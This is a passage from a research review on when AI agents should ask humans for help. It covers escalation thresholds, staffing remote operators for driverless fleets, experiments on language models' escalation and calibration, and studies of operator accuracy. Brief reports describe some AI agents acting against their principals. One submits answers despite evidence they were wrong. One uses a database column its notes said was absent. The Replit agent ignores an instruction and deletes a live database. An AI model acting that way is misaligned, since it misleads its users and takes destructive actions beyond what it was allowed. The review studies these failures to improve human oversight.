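Another approach directly estimates the benefit of asking. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), the agent asks when help is likely enough to materially improve its output. For questions with a checkable answer, the paper counts help as beneficial when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. This leaves out cases where the human turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the agent and the human are each right 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and the agent always adopts the human's answer. Asking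 then corrects a wrong answer in 9 per cent of cases and replaces a right answer with a wrong one in another 9 per cent, so overall accuracy does not improve. The difference between h and p accounts for both effects.

### Records of how people answer

To learn when to defer, a system needs records of cases with both the human's answer and the correct one. Early methods for teams required every member's answer to every training case. The method of Alves and colleagues needs only one person's answer per case, because it trains a single model on the whole team's records. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method by Nguyen and others that fills in missing answers statistically and builds workload limits into training. Madras and colleagues suggest that data from many people may be enough to train a system that defers to a new person, because people tend to make similar mistakes.

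Even so, estimating an accuracy of 97 per cent to within 2 percentage points takes about 300 checked answers. Covering 20 kinds of scene takes 6,000, and a new screen layout or group of operators may require a new set of answers. Measuring real operators therefore matters more for setting the threshold than refining the theory.

An agent in use also gets a biased sample of feedback, because when it acts without asking, it gets no human answer to compare with its own and may never learn whether it was right. An agent that happens to do well on its first few cases of some kind may stop asking about such cases and never discover that it was lucky. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, avoid this by having the agent use a cautiously low estimate of its own accuracy until it has enough evidence. Kiyani and colleagues instead have it ask in a small, random share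 of the cases where it would otherwise act. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, send some cases to reviewers mainly to help the system learn, but allow only one such case in the queue at a time.

Both queueing studies, by Saketos and colleagues and by Lykouris and Weng, assume that the human's answer is correct. If the answer may be wrong, asking more often doesn't reveal h. To estimate it, someone must compare the human's answers with what happened afterwards or with a second person's judgement.

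### Seventy operators and 3,000 cars

So far we have assumed that an operator is always free. Whether this is realistic depends on how often agents ask for help and how long each answer takes. Waymo has about 70 people on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, but Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies Senator Markey questioned disclosed how often its remote staff help. In the following example, we therefore assume that each vehicle makes a request every 30 minutes and that an operator takes 30 seconds to handle it.

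The fleet then makes 100 requests a minute, which occupy 50 people on average. With 70 on duty, only about one request in 200 has to wait, by the standard queueing formula for random arrivals and handling times. If requests rise by 30 per cent, over 40 per cent have to wait, though for only about six seconds on average. If they rise by 40 per cent, they use all the capacity and the queue grows without limit. The same happens if requests stay at 100 a minute but each takes 42 seconds to answer instead of 30.

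The claim that the queue grows without limit assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many cars are stuck. In a real fleet, a waiting car makes no new requests, so requests slow down as more cars wait, which gives some protection. If each car asked every 20 minutes, the queue would settle at about 130 cars, each waiting just under a minute. But a stopped car may block others, which then ask for help too, and these extra requests could cancel the protection.

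The assumed request rate may be too high. Waymo (2026) says its vehicles drive over four million miles a week, so that rate, if it continued all week, would mean about one request every four miles. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) uses a much lower rate. It estimates staffing needs from disengagements, the switches out of autonomous mode that companies report during testing. Waymo had one every 11,154 miles in 2018. At that rate, today's fleet would need help about twice an hour, and one person could handle it. Waymo keeps 70 people on duty, so disengagements are evidently a poor guide to how often driverless cars ask for help.

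### Why simultaneous requests are different

Independent requests are easy to staff for because they average out. In the example, the number of busy operators has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7, so 70 people provide a margin of nearly three standard deviations. A fleet ten times as large would occupy 500 people on average, but the standard deviation would rise only to about 22. The same margin would take about 563 people, rather than ten times 70. Daw and colleagues calculate that Los Angeles, with 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis, would need only 1.8 times as many operators.

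When requests arrive in groups, the workload varies more, so more staff are needed even at the same average rate. If the same 100 requests a minute came in groups of ten, the mean would still be 50, but the standard deviation would rise to about 17 and the same margin would take about 97 people. Daw and colleagues prove that, for large groups, doubling the size of every group doubles the staff required. Planners who treat groups as a higher rate of single requests will therefore hire too few people.

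A power cut that knocks out traffic lights, as in San Francisco in December 2025, can produce a very large group of requests at once. Suppose 500 cars ask for help at the same moment while the usual 100 requests a minute continue. Twenty operators are free, so 480 requests wait. The team can answer 140 requests a minute, but 100 of those are new, so the queue shrinks by 40 a minute and takes 12 minutes to clear. Answering everyone immediately would take 550 operators, nearly all of whom would be idle on an ordinary day.

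### A price for the operator's time

When operators are scarce, a request takes up an operator's time and also delays every request behind it. The agent should take that delay into account. In the power-cut example, suppose another car asks for help when 480 requests are waiting. The queue will be one place longer for the next 12 minutes, which adds 12 minutes of waiting in total. The new car waits about 3.4 of those minutes, and cars that ask later wait the other 8.6.

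If a question normally costs 10 and each extra minute of waiting costs 4, the price of a request is 10 plus 4 times the number of minutes until the queue clears. With an error cost of 200 and operators who are right 97 per cent of the time, the thresholds are:

| Requests waiting | Minutes until the queue clears | Price of a request | Escalation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 92% |
| 120 | 3 | 22 | 86% |
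| 240 | 6 | 34 | 80% |
| 480 | 12 | 58 | 68% |

A car that counted only its own wait would use a threshold of 85 per cent at the longest queue and ask too often. When operators are idle, however, their time costs the company almost nothing extra, so the threshold should rise.

The table slightly overstates the loss from adding a case to the queue, because lower thresholds reduce later requests, so the queue clears sooner. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by working backwards, as Shaikh does, and calculating at each step how much one more waiting case adds to all future losses. They prove that the best policy is still a threshold, which falls as the queue grows. They assume that experts never make mistakes, so their threshold is 1 minus the ratio of this added loss to the loss from an error. For fallible experts, h would replace the 1.

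Adjusting for the expert's queue doesn't make up for unreliable confidence scores. Saketos and colleagues tested several policies on questions that language models had answered. In each round, one new question arrived and the expert had a 35 per cent chance of clearing one. On medical exam questions, the models' confidence was a poor predictor of their accuracy. A policy that adjusted for the queue but trusted these confidence scores had 20 to 65 times the excess loss of the researchers' best learning method.

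Lykouris and Weng propose a simpler rule for social media posts. The system sends a post to a human reviewer if the expected harm from leaving the decision to the machine, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. The rule requires no forecast of how many posts will arrive or how many reviewers will be at work. A fixed threshold sends reviewers too many posts at busy times and too few at quiet ones. In simulations, their rule did substantially better than methods that ignored congestion.

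### When a lower threshold is unsafe

At a threshold of 68 per cent, an agent may act with nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong. This is acceptable if a mistake means a detour. If a mistake could injure a road worker, which is weighted at 10,000 in the formula, the threshold falls only from 96.9 per cent with no queue to 96.4 per cent with 480 requests waiting, because asking for help adds little weight compared with the error even when the queue is long. The load-dependent rule therefore protects dangerous cases as long as the agent knows which cases are dangerous. A company that used a single threshold for all cases and lowered it during a rush would lose this protection.

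The agent can also stop, if it has a safe fallback. It should compare the expected cost of acting, (1 − p) × E, with that of asking, Q + (1 − h) × E, and that of stopping, F, and choose the lowest. Suppose F is 100 and the possible error costs 10,000. Acting is better than stopping only if the agent is more than 99 per cent sure. Asking costs at least 310, because a human who is wrong 3 per cent of the time adds an expected error cost of 300. Unless it is that sure, the car should stop even if an operator is free, and wait until the scene changes or someone can inspect it in person.

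Because hundreds of stopped cars can block emergency crews, F may rise at the same moment as the price of asking.

Operators' load often peaks in emergencies. In a power cut, flood or fire, the cars meet scenes unlike their training data, so p falls while their stated confidence may stay high. Mistakes may do more harm because emergency crews are in the road. The scenes are unfamiliar to the operators too, and they hurry. Saketos and colleagues assume that the agent's accuracy at each level of confidence stays the same and that the experts' capacity is unrelated to how hard the cases are. Lykouris and Weng allow the mix of posts to change over time but keep the risk of each type fixed. Neither model covers an emergency that lengthens the queue and makes the agents less accurate at the same time.

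A long queue should therefore lower the confidence an agent needs to act alone only where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. For other decisions, the agent should stop whenever its confidence is below a set minimum, however long the queue. A sudden rise in similar requests is also evidence that the agents' confidence is unreliable, so they should be more cautious. The money a company saves by employing fewer operators may be better spent on making stops less harmful, for example by programming cars to leave a junction before stopping.

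### Getting more from the same operators

A company can also shorten the queue without changing the threshold. The simplest method is triage, which means answering urgent requests first, such as one from a car stuck on a railway crossing. If each request causes a steady loss while it waits, the exact rule from scheduling theory is to divide the loss per minute by the number of minutes the answer will take, and to start with the highest result. A car that loses 4 units a minute and needs a 30-second answer scores 8, while one that loses 6 units a minute and needs a two-minute answer scores 3. Answering the 30-second request first leads to a total loss of 17 units, compared with 22 in the other order.

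Triage depends on the agent correctly assessing how urgent its problem is. A car may not detect that it is blocking a fire engine, so operators need a way to move it up the queue. Lykouris and Weng's system prioritises the type of post with the most cases waiting, adjusted for how long such posts take to review. They recommend grouping types with similar review times, since separate queues for thousands of types would be unmanageable.

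When many agents fill the queue because they have the same problem, one answer may serve them all. If 500 cars ask for help with dark traffic lights and operators take 30 seconds to answer each car separately, the work takes 250 minutes. If the cars are at 25 junctions and operators instead answer once per junction, taking a minute for each, the work takes 25 minutes.

When many cars share one answer, a mistake in it also affects them all. With operators who are right 97 per cent of the time, 500 separate answers would contain about 15 errors, scattered across the city. A single answer for all 500 cars has a 3 per cent chance of misdirecting them all. The average number of errors is the same, but the worst case is far worse. Asking three people and taking the majority view reduces the chance of a wrong answer to about 0.3 per cent if their errors are independent. However, three people who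 see the same misleading picture may well make the same mistake. Each car should still check the shared answer against its own surroundings.

Agents can also ask early. A car that sees roadworks two minutes ahead can send its question while it drives, so a two-minute queue doesn't delay its passengers. Suppose a question takes operator time worth 6 units, and asking early saves delay worth 8 units if the question proves necessary. The car should ask early as long as fewer than about 57 per cent of such questions turn out to be unnecessary. When the queue is long, operator time is more valuable, so the acceptable share is lower.

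Daw and colleagues study a more ambitious version called look-ahead assistance. A computer simulates many scenes that the car might soon meet, a pool of operators answers all of them, and the car uses the answer that fits what it finds. The car gets help almost immediately, but simulating ten scenes per request would occupy 500 operators in the example instead of 50. This approach suits rare, dangerous cases when plenty of staff are available, but would work very badly during a rush.

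An agent can withdraw a request once it has solved the problem itself, as Waymo's cars usually do. A longer queue produces more withdrawals per minute, which limits its growth. If requests arrive at 150 a minute, operators answer 140, and each waiting car has a 10 per cent chance per minute of solving its own problem, the queue settles at about 100 cars. A withdrawn request must disappear from the operator's screen at once, or operators will waste time on it. Withdrawals help much less in a power cut, because the traffic lights stay dark however long the cars wait.

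## Experiments on models: do they ask at the right time, and can they be trained to?

An agent built on a language model rarely receives the probabilities and costs that the threshold formulas need. It either asks or carries on, so researchers have to infer its threshold from what it does.

### Thresholds that nobody chose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on decisions that people had already made. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether readers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user had rated higher. A prediction counted as right if it matched the recorded decision.

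In the first of two turns, the model read a case and made a prediction, with a one-sentence reason. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human. Most runs also included an accuracy signal, a sentence giving the success rate of a simple statistical rule on similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The signal let the researchers control how confident the model should be, and so separate its threshold for escalating from its estimate of its own accuracy.

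Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but overall escalation rates differed widely between models. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and defined its implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column below shows how many times worse than a question an error would have to be to justify that threshold, calculated by applying the basic rule in reverse.

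| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100 per cent means that the fitted line stays above one half even at complete certainty. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's is 38 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's.

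These runs included no information about costs, so a threshold of 53 or 91 per cent isn't wrong in itself, but nobody chose it. A company that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano to save money would get an agent that asks far more often, even with the same instructions.

The researchers removed the signal to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often without the signal as it had when the signal stated 85 per cent, they took 85 per cent as its estimate. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. The models' average estimates ranged from 76 to 97 per cent, while their actual average accuracy ranged only from 75 to 80 per cent. The method is indirect, and a model may escalate more without the signal simply because it has less information. If so, the models are more overconfident than these figures suggest.

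Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80 per cent on average and was right 78 per cent of the time, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one type of loan application and overestimated it by 27 on one type of Wikipedia comment. With the same threshold for every task, it would ask needlessly about the loans and too rarely about the comments.

Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the numbers will not carry over to newer ones. The lack of any pattern by size is more useful, because it means developers have to measure a new model's threshold and can't predict it from an older related model.

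### Telling a model what errors cost

The researchers then told two of the models that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75 per cent. They also let the models reason for longer before choosing. The table shows the share of choices that matched the rule. Choosing at random would score 50 per cent.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
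| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither reasoning nor stating the costs did much alone. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so it acted too often. Stating the costs helped only when the model could also reason about what they implied. Each change alone helped GPT-5-mini, perhaps because its reasoning can't be switched off completely. The right choice takes one multiplication to work out, but even with both changes GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight.

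Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, removed nearly all of these errors. The examples showed the calculation step by step: read the accuracy from the signal, find the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. If the signal gives an accuracy of 91 per cent and one error counts as much as 20 questions, the result is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, so the model should escalate. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on three of the four datasets, with cost ratios from 2 to 50. It then chose correctly in nearly every test case, including those from the film ratings dataset, which was left out of training.

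When the researchers removed the accuracy signal, the score fell to about 84 per cent. The model still followed the template but made up an accuracy, typically between 75 and 85 per cent. With a figure in that range, it makes almost the same choice in every case at a given cost ratio. It acts if an error is counted as two or four times as bad as a question, and asks if an error is counted as eight or more times as bad. At most ratios, that choice happens to be right for most cases. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends on the real accuracy of each case, the model was right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time.

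So the model had learned to apply the escalation rule but not to estimate its own reliability. It resembled the agent in the theory that reports 93 per cent confidence about everything, except that its figure was also too high. Ordinary code could do the rule's multiplication just as well. The difficult part is producing a probability that is higher for the cases the model gets right, and the model could not learn that from the training examples because they always supplied the probability.

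### Asking in the middle of a job

Predicting a hotel cancellation is a single decision, and the model was asked directly whether to escalate it. During a long series of steps, an agent has to notice by itself that it should stop and ask.

Robotics researchers took up these questions early. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. For example, a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave may find a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo has a language model list possible next steps as multiple-choice options, uses conformal prediction to discard the unlikely ones, and asks a human if more than one remains. To make conformal prediction's statistical guarantee cover a whole task, KnowNo scores each practice task by the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step.

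In one test of KnowNo, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it had been told. With a target success rate of 75 per cent, it completed 74 per cent of tasks, against 38 per cent without help. But it asked for help at 58 per cent of steps, and at least once in 92 per cent of tasks. KnowNo holds the error rate steady and lets the number of questions vary, so a weaker model asks more. In a kitchen task, replacing Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 raised the rate of requests from 67 to 86 per cent, with the same planning success. This variation would be a serious drawback for a company with a fixed number of operators. KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the human always answers correctly.

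In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) instead start from a budget of about five escalations per task, from a small model to a larger one. Their agent does simulated household chores, described in text, in up to 50 steps. The small model proposes each action, and the system calculates the action's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to its own words. If the perplexity exceeds a threshold, the larger model takes that step. The researchers set the threshold to match the budget.

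The small model, Qwen3-80B, completed 68 per cent of the chores alone. Handing about 15 per cent of steps to the much larger Qwen3-480B raised this to 79 per cent, which matched the large model working alone, at less than a third of the price. Handing over steps at random raised it to 76 per cent, so most of the gain came from having a better model take some of the steps, regardless of which ones. The remaining three-point difference is within the margin of error. In a second environment, where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, handing steps to GPT-5.2 led to success 95 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for GPT-5.2 alone.

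The weak point is the confidence signal. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark 2,411 of the small model's steps as right or wrong. A randomly chosen wrong step had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen right one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Measuring perplexity over the model's written reasoning instead of its chosen action lowered this to 62 per cent. The signal also tends to come late. In the household chores, requests clustered towards the end of runs that were already failing, as the small model became less sure the further it went wrong. By then the agent may have done damage that a person would have to undo.

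Longer reasoning can weaken the signal further. Farzaneh and Simeone found that a small model may settle on a poor action early, then become so confident in it through further reasoning that the system never asks for help. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to stop the reasoning once the intended action no longer changes. On three kinds of task, this cut reasoning by 43 to 65 per cent compared with systems that only decide when to hand over. Reasoning helped in the cost experiment, where the models used it to apply a stated rule to a stated accuracy. But when the request depends on the agent's own confidence, more reasoning can raise that confidence without improving the action. Qwen3.5-9B similarly escalated less when it reasoned without knowing the costs.

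### Noticing that something is missing

In many real jobs, the agent is skilled enough but somebody has left out a fact it needs. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents notice such gaps. The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks that strong models could mostly solve and planted three to five gaps in each. Some gaps are missing facts, as when a database question asks for "quick pit stops" and nothing defines "quick". Others are ambiguous requests or conflicting requirements. The agent can't work out or guess the missing information, but it can ask a simulated human, who answers any question that addresses a gap and otherwise replies only that the question is irrelevant.

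The agents tested in the paper did badly when they had to ask for information. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39 per cent when it had to ask for it. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86 to 5 per cent. Programming tasks were harder still, and each of the four main models solved fewer than 10 per cent of them when it had to ask.

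Part of the collapse occurs because one missed gap ruins the task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks. At that rate, if each gap is independent, it would ask about all four gaps in a four-gap task only 14 per cent of the time. Even a rate of 90 per cent per gap would raise that to only 66 per cent. An agent that works through long jobs therefore needs to be very good at noticing gaps before its results are dependable.

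The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task, although the tasks had four gaps on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked between six and seven, but only 36 per cent of its questions addressed a gap. In one run, GPT-5.4 had notes stating that a particular column did not exist in the database, but used the column anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck. Yet in eight of 20 database failures where it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong. It could have used the question tool at any point. The sample is small, and another language model classified the failures, but the pattern matters for training because an agent may detect its uncertainty and still not act on it.

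Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. Given the task description but no access to the database, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it had access. An agent required to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps in these tasks.

Newer models do much better. On 5 December 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77 and GPT-6 Astra at 65. These appear to be shares of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38 on the leaderboard, against 24 in the paper across both kinds of task, so the test procedure has probably changed and leaderboard scores are comparable only with each other. The best leaderboard score has roughly doubled since Claude Opus 4.6. But newer models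 aren't always better, as Gemini 4 Carbon scores 50 and the earlier Gemini 4 Argon scores 62.

The leaderboard scores show that under-escalation on such tasks can largely be fixed. They are less informative about over-escalation, because the share of tasks solved doesn't fall if an agent asks 20 needless questions. Trinh and colleagues therefore also calculate Ask-F1, which combines the share of gaps the agent asks about with the share of its questions that address a gap. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5 per cent. But every task has at least three gaps, so Ask-F1 cannot show how often an agent interrupts people when nothing is missing. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could train on them.

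### Why guessing pays

Some of the reluctance to ask probably comes from how developers score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", scoring it the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. A model that developers select or train for high scores will therefore learn to guess. One of the ten is SWE-bench, a standard test for coding agents, where a program either passes its tests or fails. An agent that stops to ask which behaviour the user wanted scores zero, the same as one that builds the wrong thing.

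Training on people's preferences can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people comparing answers often prefer a confident, fluent one to a hedged one, so a model trained to please them learns to sound sure.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52 per cent, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. Scoring by accuracy alone would rank the older model higher, though it made nearly three times as many errors.

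The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and to set a matching penalty. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then scores on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only if the model is surer than the target. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. With a penalty of 3, o4-mini would lose about 2 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 0.6. The newer model is far ahead, but it would still have done better to decline every question.

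The same scheme can serve as a reward for asking. In the running example, where a question costs 10 and an error 200, the target is 95 per cent and the penalty for an error is 19. A right answer then scores 20 points more than a wrong one and 1 point more than a question, the same ratio as 200 to 10. If the human is right only 97 per cent of the time, asking should score −0.6 instead of 0, which lowers the break-even point to the 92 per cent found earlier.

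Stating the target matters as much as setting the penalty. A model whose instructions give the target can learn to be bold about renaming a file and cautious about deleting a database, instead of learning one compromise for both. Testers can then change the target and check whether the model's error rate changes to match. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) renew the argument that accuracy scores reward unwarranted guessing. They add that some errors are unavoidable, because a model can't reliably learn facts that its training text mentions only once. No scoring scheme will remove those errors, but a good one can stop the model from presenting them as fact.

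A heavy penalty can also keep an agent from learning when to act. If an agent is right 60 per cent of the time and can't yet tell its good cases from its bad ones, a penalty of 19 means it loses 7 points on average whenever it acts. It will soon learn to ask about everything, and then it gets no more feedback on its own decisions and can't improve. Varying the stated target during training would probably help, since the agent would still meet cases where acting pays.

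### Four ways to change when a model asks

Prompting is the cheapest method and doesn't require access to the model's internals. But the same sentence about costs raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11 points and Qwen3.5-9B's by 2, so an instruction that works for one model may do little for its replacement. An agent can also ignore an instruction, as the Replit agent did when it deleted a live database.

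Fine-tuning on worked examples makes behaviour more consistent, and in the cost experiment the training carried over to a new kind of decision. It fails when the inputs are bad. The trained model calculated correctly from an accuracy figure it had made up, and anyone reading the neat calculation might trust the result more than they should.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of what it tries, can teach an agent to find gaps in its information even when nothing signals them. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B this way on 120 of their tasks. Each question that addressed a gap earned 0.3 points, each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1, and the model earned up to 1 more point at the end, depending on the share of gaps it had asked about. On tasks kept out of training, it asked about more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. A model trained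 only on database tasks also improved at programming tasks, and one trained only on programming tasks improved at database tasks. This suggests that the training taught something general about missing information, but there were only 30 test tasks of each kind, so a single task changes the result by more than 3 percentage points.

The reward also implicitly sets a threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, a useful question earns 0.3 points plus another 0.25 at the end, for a total of 0.55, and a useless one loses 0.1. Asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance that the question is useful exceeds about 15 per cent. That threshold may suit a programmer sitting at the next desk, but it would swamp a remote operator who serves 40 vehicles. Raising the penalty for a useless question to 0.55 would move the threshold to 50 per cent. Every training task had gaps in it, so the model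 could not learn that sometimes it should ask nothing.

This kind of training requires knowing which questions were useful. That is easy in the benchmark, because people planted the gaps. In ordinary work, a developer would have to judge afterwards whether the agent would have gone wrong without the answer.

The fourth method leaves the agent as it is and trains a separate model to estimate its chance of success. Shaikh does this by running the agent on tasks with known outcomes and learning which patterns of hesitation precede failure. Raw hesitation isn't enough, because a model can be unsure of its wording but right about the substance. His bound on the excess cost shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled runs, so halving the bound takes four times as many runs. He tested the method on two small code-writing models and confirmed two of the three predictions he had registered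 in advance. Deciding during the work gave better results for the same money than waiting for a finished answer, and the estimate separated successes from failures better as the work went on.

A separate estimate still fails when the agent is confident but wrong. It also depends on the agent it was built for, so if a new version of the model shows uncertainty in different places, the developer will have to collect labelled runs again.

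The methods can be combined, because they deal with different parts of the problem. A separate model can supply the probability, and ordinary code can compare it with the threshold, so a language model can't get the multiplication wrong or ignore the result. Reinforcement learning seems better suited to noticing gaps and asking about them precisely, which a fixed comparison can't do.

All of this training and testing used unusually good helpers. In Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, a language model looks up the stored answer and returns it at once. In Piatrashyn and colleagues' system, the helper is a larger model that reads the whole history of the task. An agent trained with such a helper will probably ask slower, fallible people too often.

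## Experiments on people: how well remote operators answer

The threshold formula depends on how often the operator is right (h) and how much time a question takes. Researchers have measured the time fairly well, but their evidence on accuracy is weaker because it comes mostly from easy scenes.

### From request to answer

*Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) tested a workstation with seven screens on 34 people who had the kind of engineering qualification that German law requires of remote operators. In each trial, a simulated shuttle stopped and sent a request. In one scene, the shuttle treated the reflection of nearby buildings in a puddle as a possible obstacle, and the operator only had to approve driving on. In another, a parked vehicle blocked the lane and the operator had to place waypoints around it.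 In the third, the road was closed and the operator had to choose another route.

In some trials the participants also did a memory task that stood in for other control room work. They heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one before that. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Request | Time to accept it | Time to resolve it | Time to resolve it with the harder memory task |
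|---|---|---|---|
| Approve driving on | 7.1 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Place waypoints | 7.6 | 50.8 | 54.3 |
| Choose another route | 6.4 | 46.3 | 54.1 |

Without the memory task, a request therefore took between 40 and 58 seconds from start to finish. The participants already knew all three scenes because the experimenter had taken them through each one, so they probably spent much of the time working through the screens.

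Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, left out the workstation and recorded much shorter times. Participants watched panoramic videos filmed from a parked car and pressed one of four keys to continue, go left, go right or reverse. The 47 people with usable data took 5.8 seconds on average with an ordinary monitor and 4.7 seconds with a virtual-reality headset, and they were also more accurate with the headset. The scenes differed from those of Schrank and colleagues, so the comparison is rough. It suggests, though, that an operator can often decide what the car should do in about five seconds but needs much longer to enter the instruction, so simplifying the controls may save more time than improving the cameras.

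If every request took the 51 seconds needed to place waypoints, the 3,000-car fleet in the earlier example would keep 85 operators busy instead of 50, and the 70 on duty would fall behind.

### How often they are right

Mutzenich's participants were highly accurate with both displays, but her team had filmed 90 scenes and dropped the 22 hardest, where the right answer was contentious. Those scenes are probably the ones a robotaxi would most often ask about, so the accuracy she measured is too high to use as h.

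An earlier study in the same thesis shows mistakes people make when they see a road only on video. Participants described short clips of driving as if they were at the wheel. Some misjudged the car's speed, and a few didn't mention a refuse truck abandoned on the verge, although its driver might have been walking on the road ahead. One reported indicating before passing some parked cars, but the video could not have shown this. People seem to fill gaps in a remote scene with what usually happens on such roads. This helps in ordinary traffic, but agents ask for help mainly when something unusual has happened.

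### Several requests at once

In *Introducing ROADS*, 23 people guided one to four cars through roadworks. All the requests arrived together, and participants had 120 seconds to resolve them. Average workload, on a 20-point questionnaire scale, rose from 5.5 with one car to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Participants left more requests unresolved as the number of cars grew, and the cars strayed further from the middle of the lane when participants guided more than one.

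The memory task used by Schrank and colleagues had a similar effect. The harder version raised workload from 6.5 to 10.3 on a scale from 1 to 21, and participants rated their awareness of the situation lower. They took about seven seconds longer to resolve requests with the harder version than with the easier one. The slowdown compared with no memory task was not statistically significant, but participants always did the trials without the task first, so practice may have hidden part of the slowdown.

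Operators did not take longer to accept requests. However, an operator who accepts requests as quickly as before may still be overloaded, so a company that monitors only acceptance time could miss the problem.

Too little work can also cause errors. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell had 24 people watch three to nine simulated cars and call a standby driver for any that seemed stuck. The participants did best with five to seven cars. With only three, they tended to micromanage and handed over cars that needed no help. Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, according to Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025). The university also reports a considerable drop in performance at nine cars, but according to the paper's abstract, people could handle temporary surges of up to nine without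 significant degradation. Waymo's operators wait for requests instead of watching particular cars, so these limits apply better to services with continuous monitoring.

### Delay and poor video

Most experiments on delay involve remote driving. In *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), 25 people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car past hazards such as roadworks and a rolling obstacle. The simulator already had a delay of about 413 milliseconds between turning the wheel and seeing the result on screen. The researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds and reduced the video bitrate from 9,000 kilobits per second to 2,000 or 500.

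With 300 milliseconds of added delay and the better of the two reduced pictures, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the average in the best condition. With the same delay and the worse picture, people drove significantly more slowly than in the best condition and reported more mental demand and effort. Crashes were 2.3 times as frequent with 300 milliseconds of added delay as with 100, but they were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6.

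The researchers also conclude that heart rate gives earlier warning of overload than questionnaires do. This needs confirmation, because in their published estimates longer delay raises both heart rate and the interval between heartbeats, which should shorten as heart rate rises.

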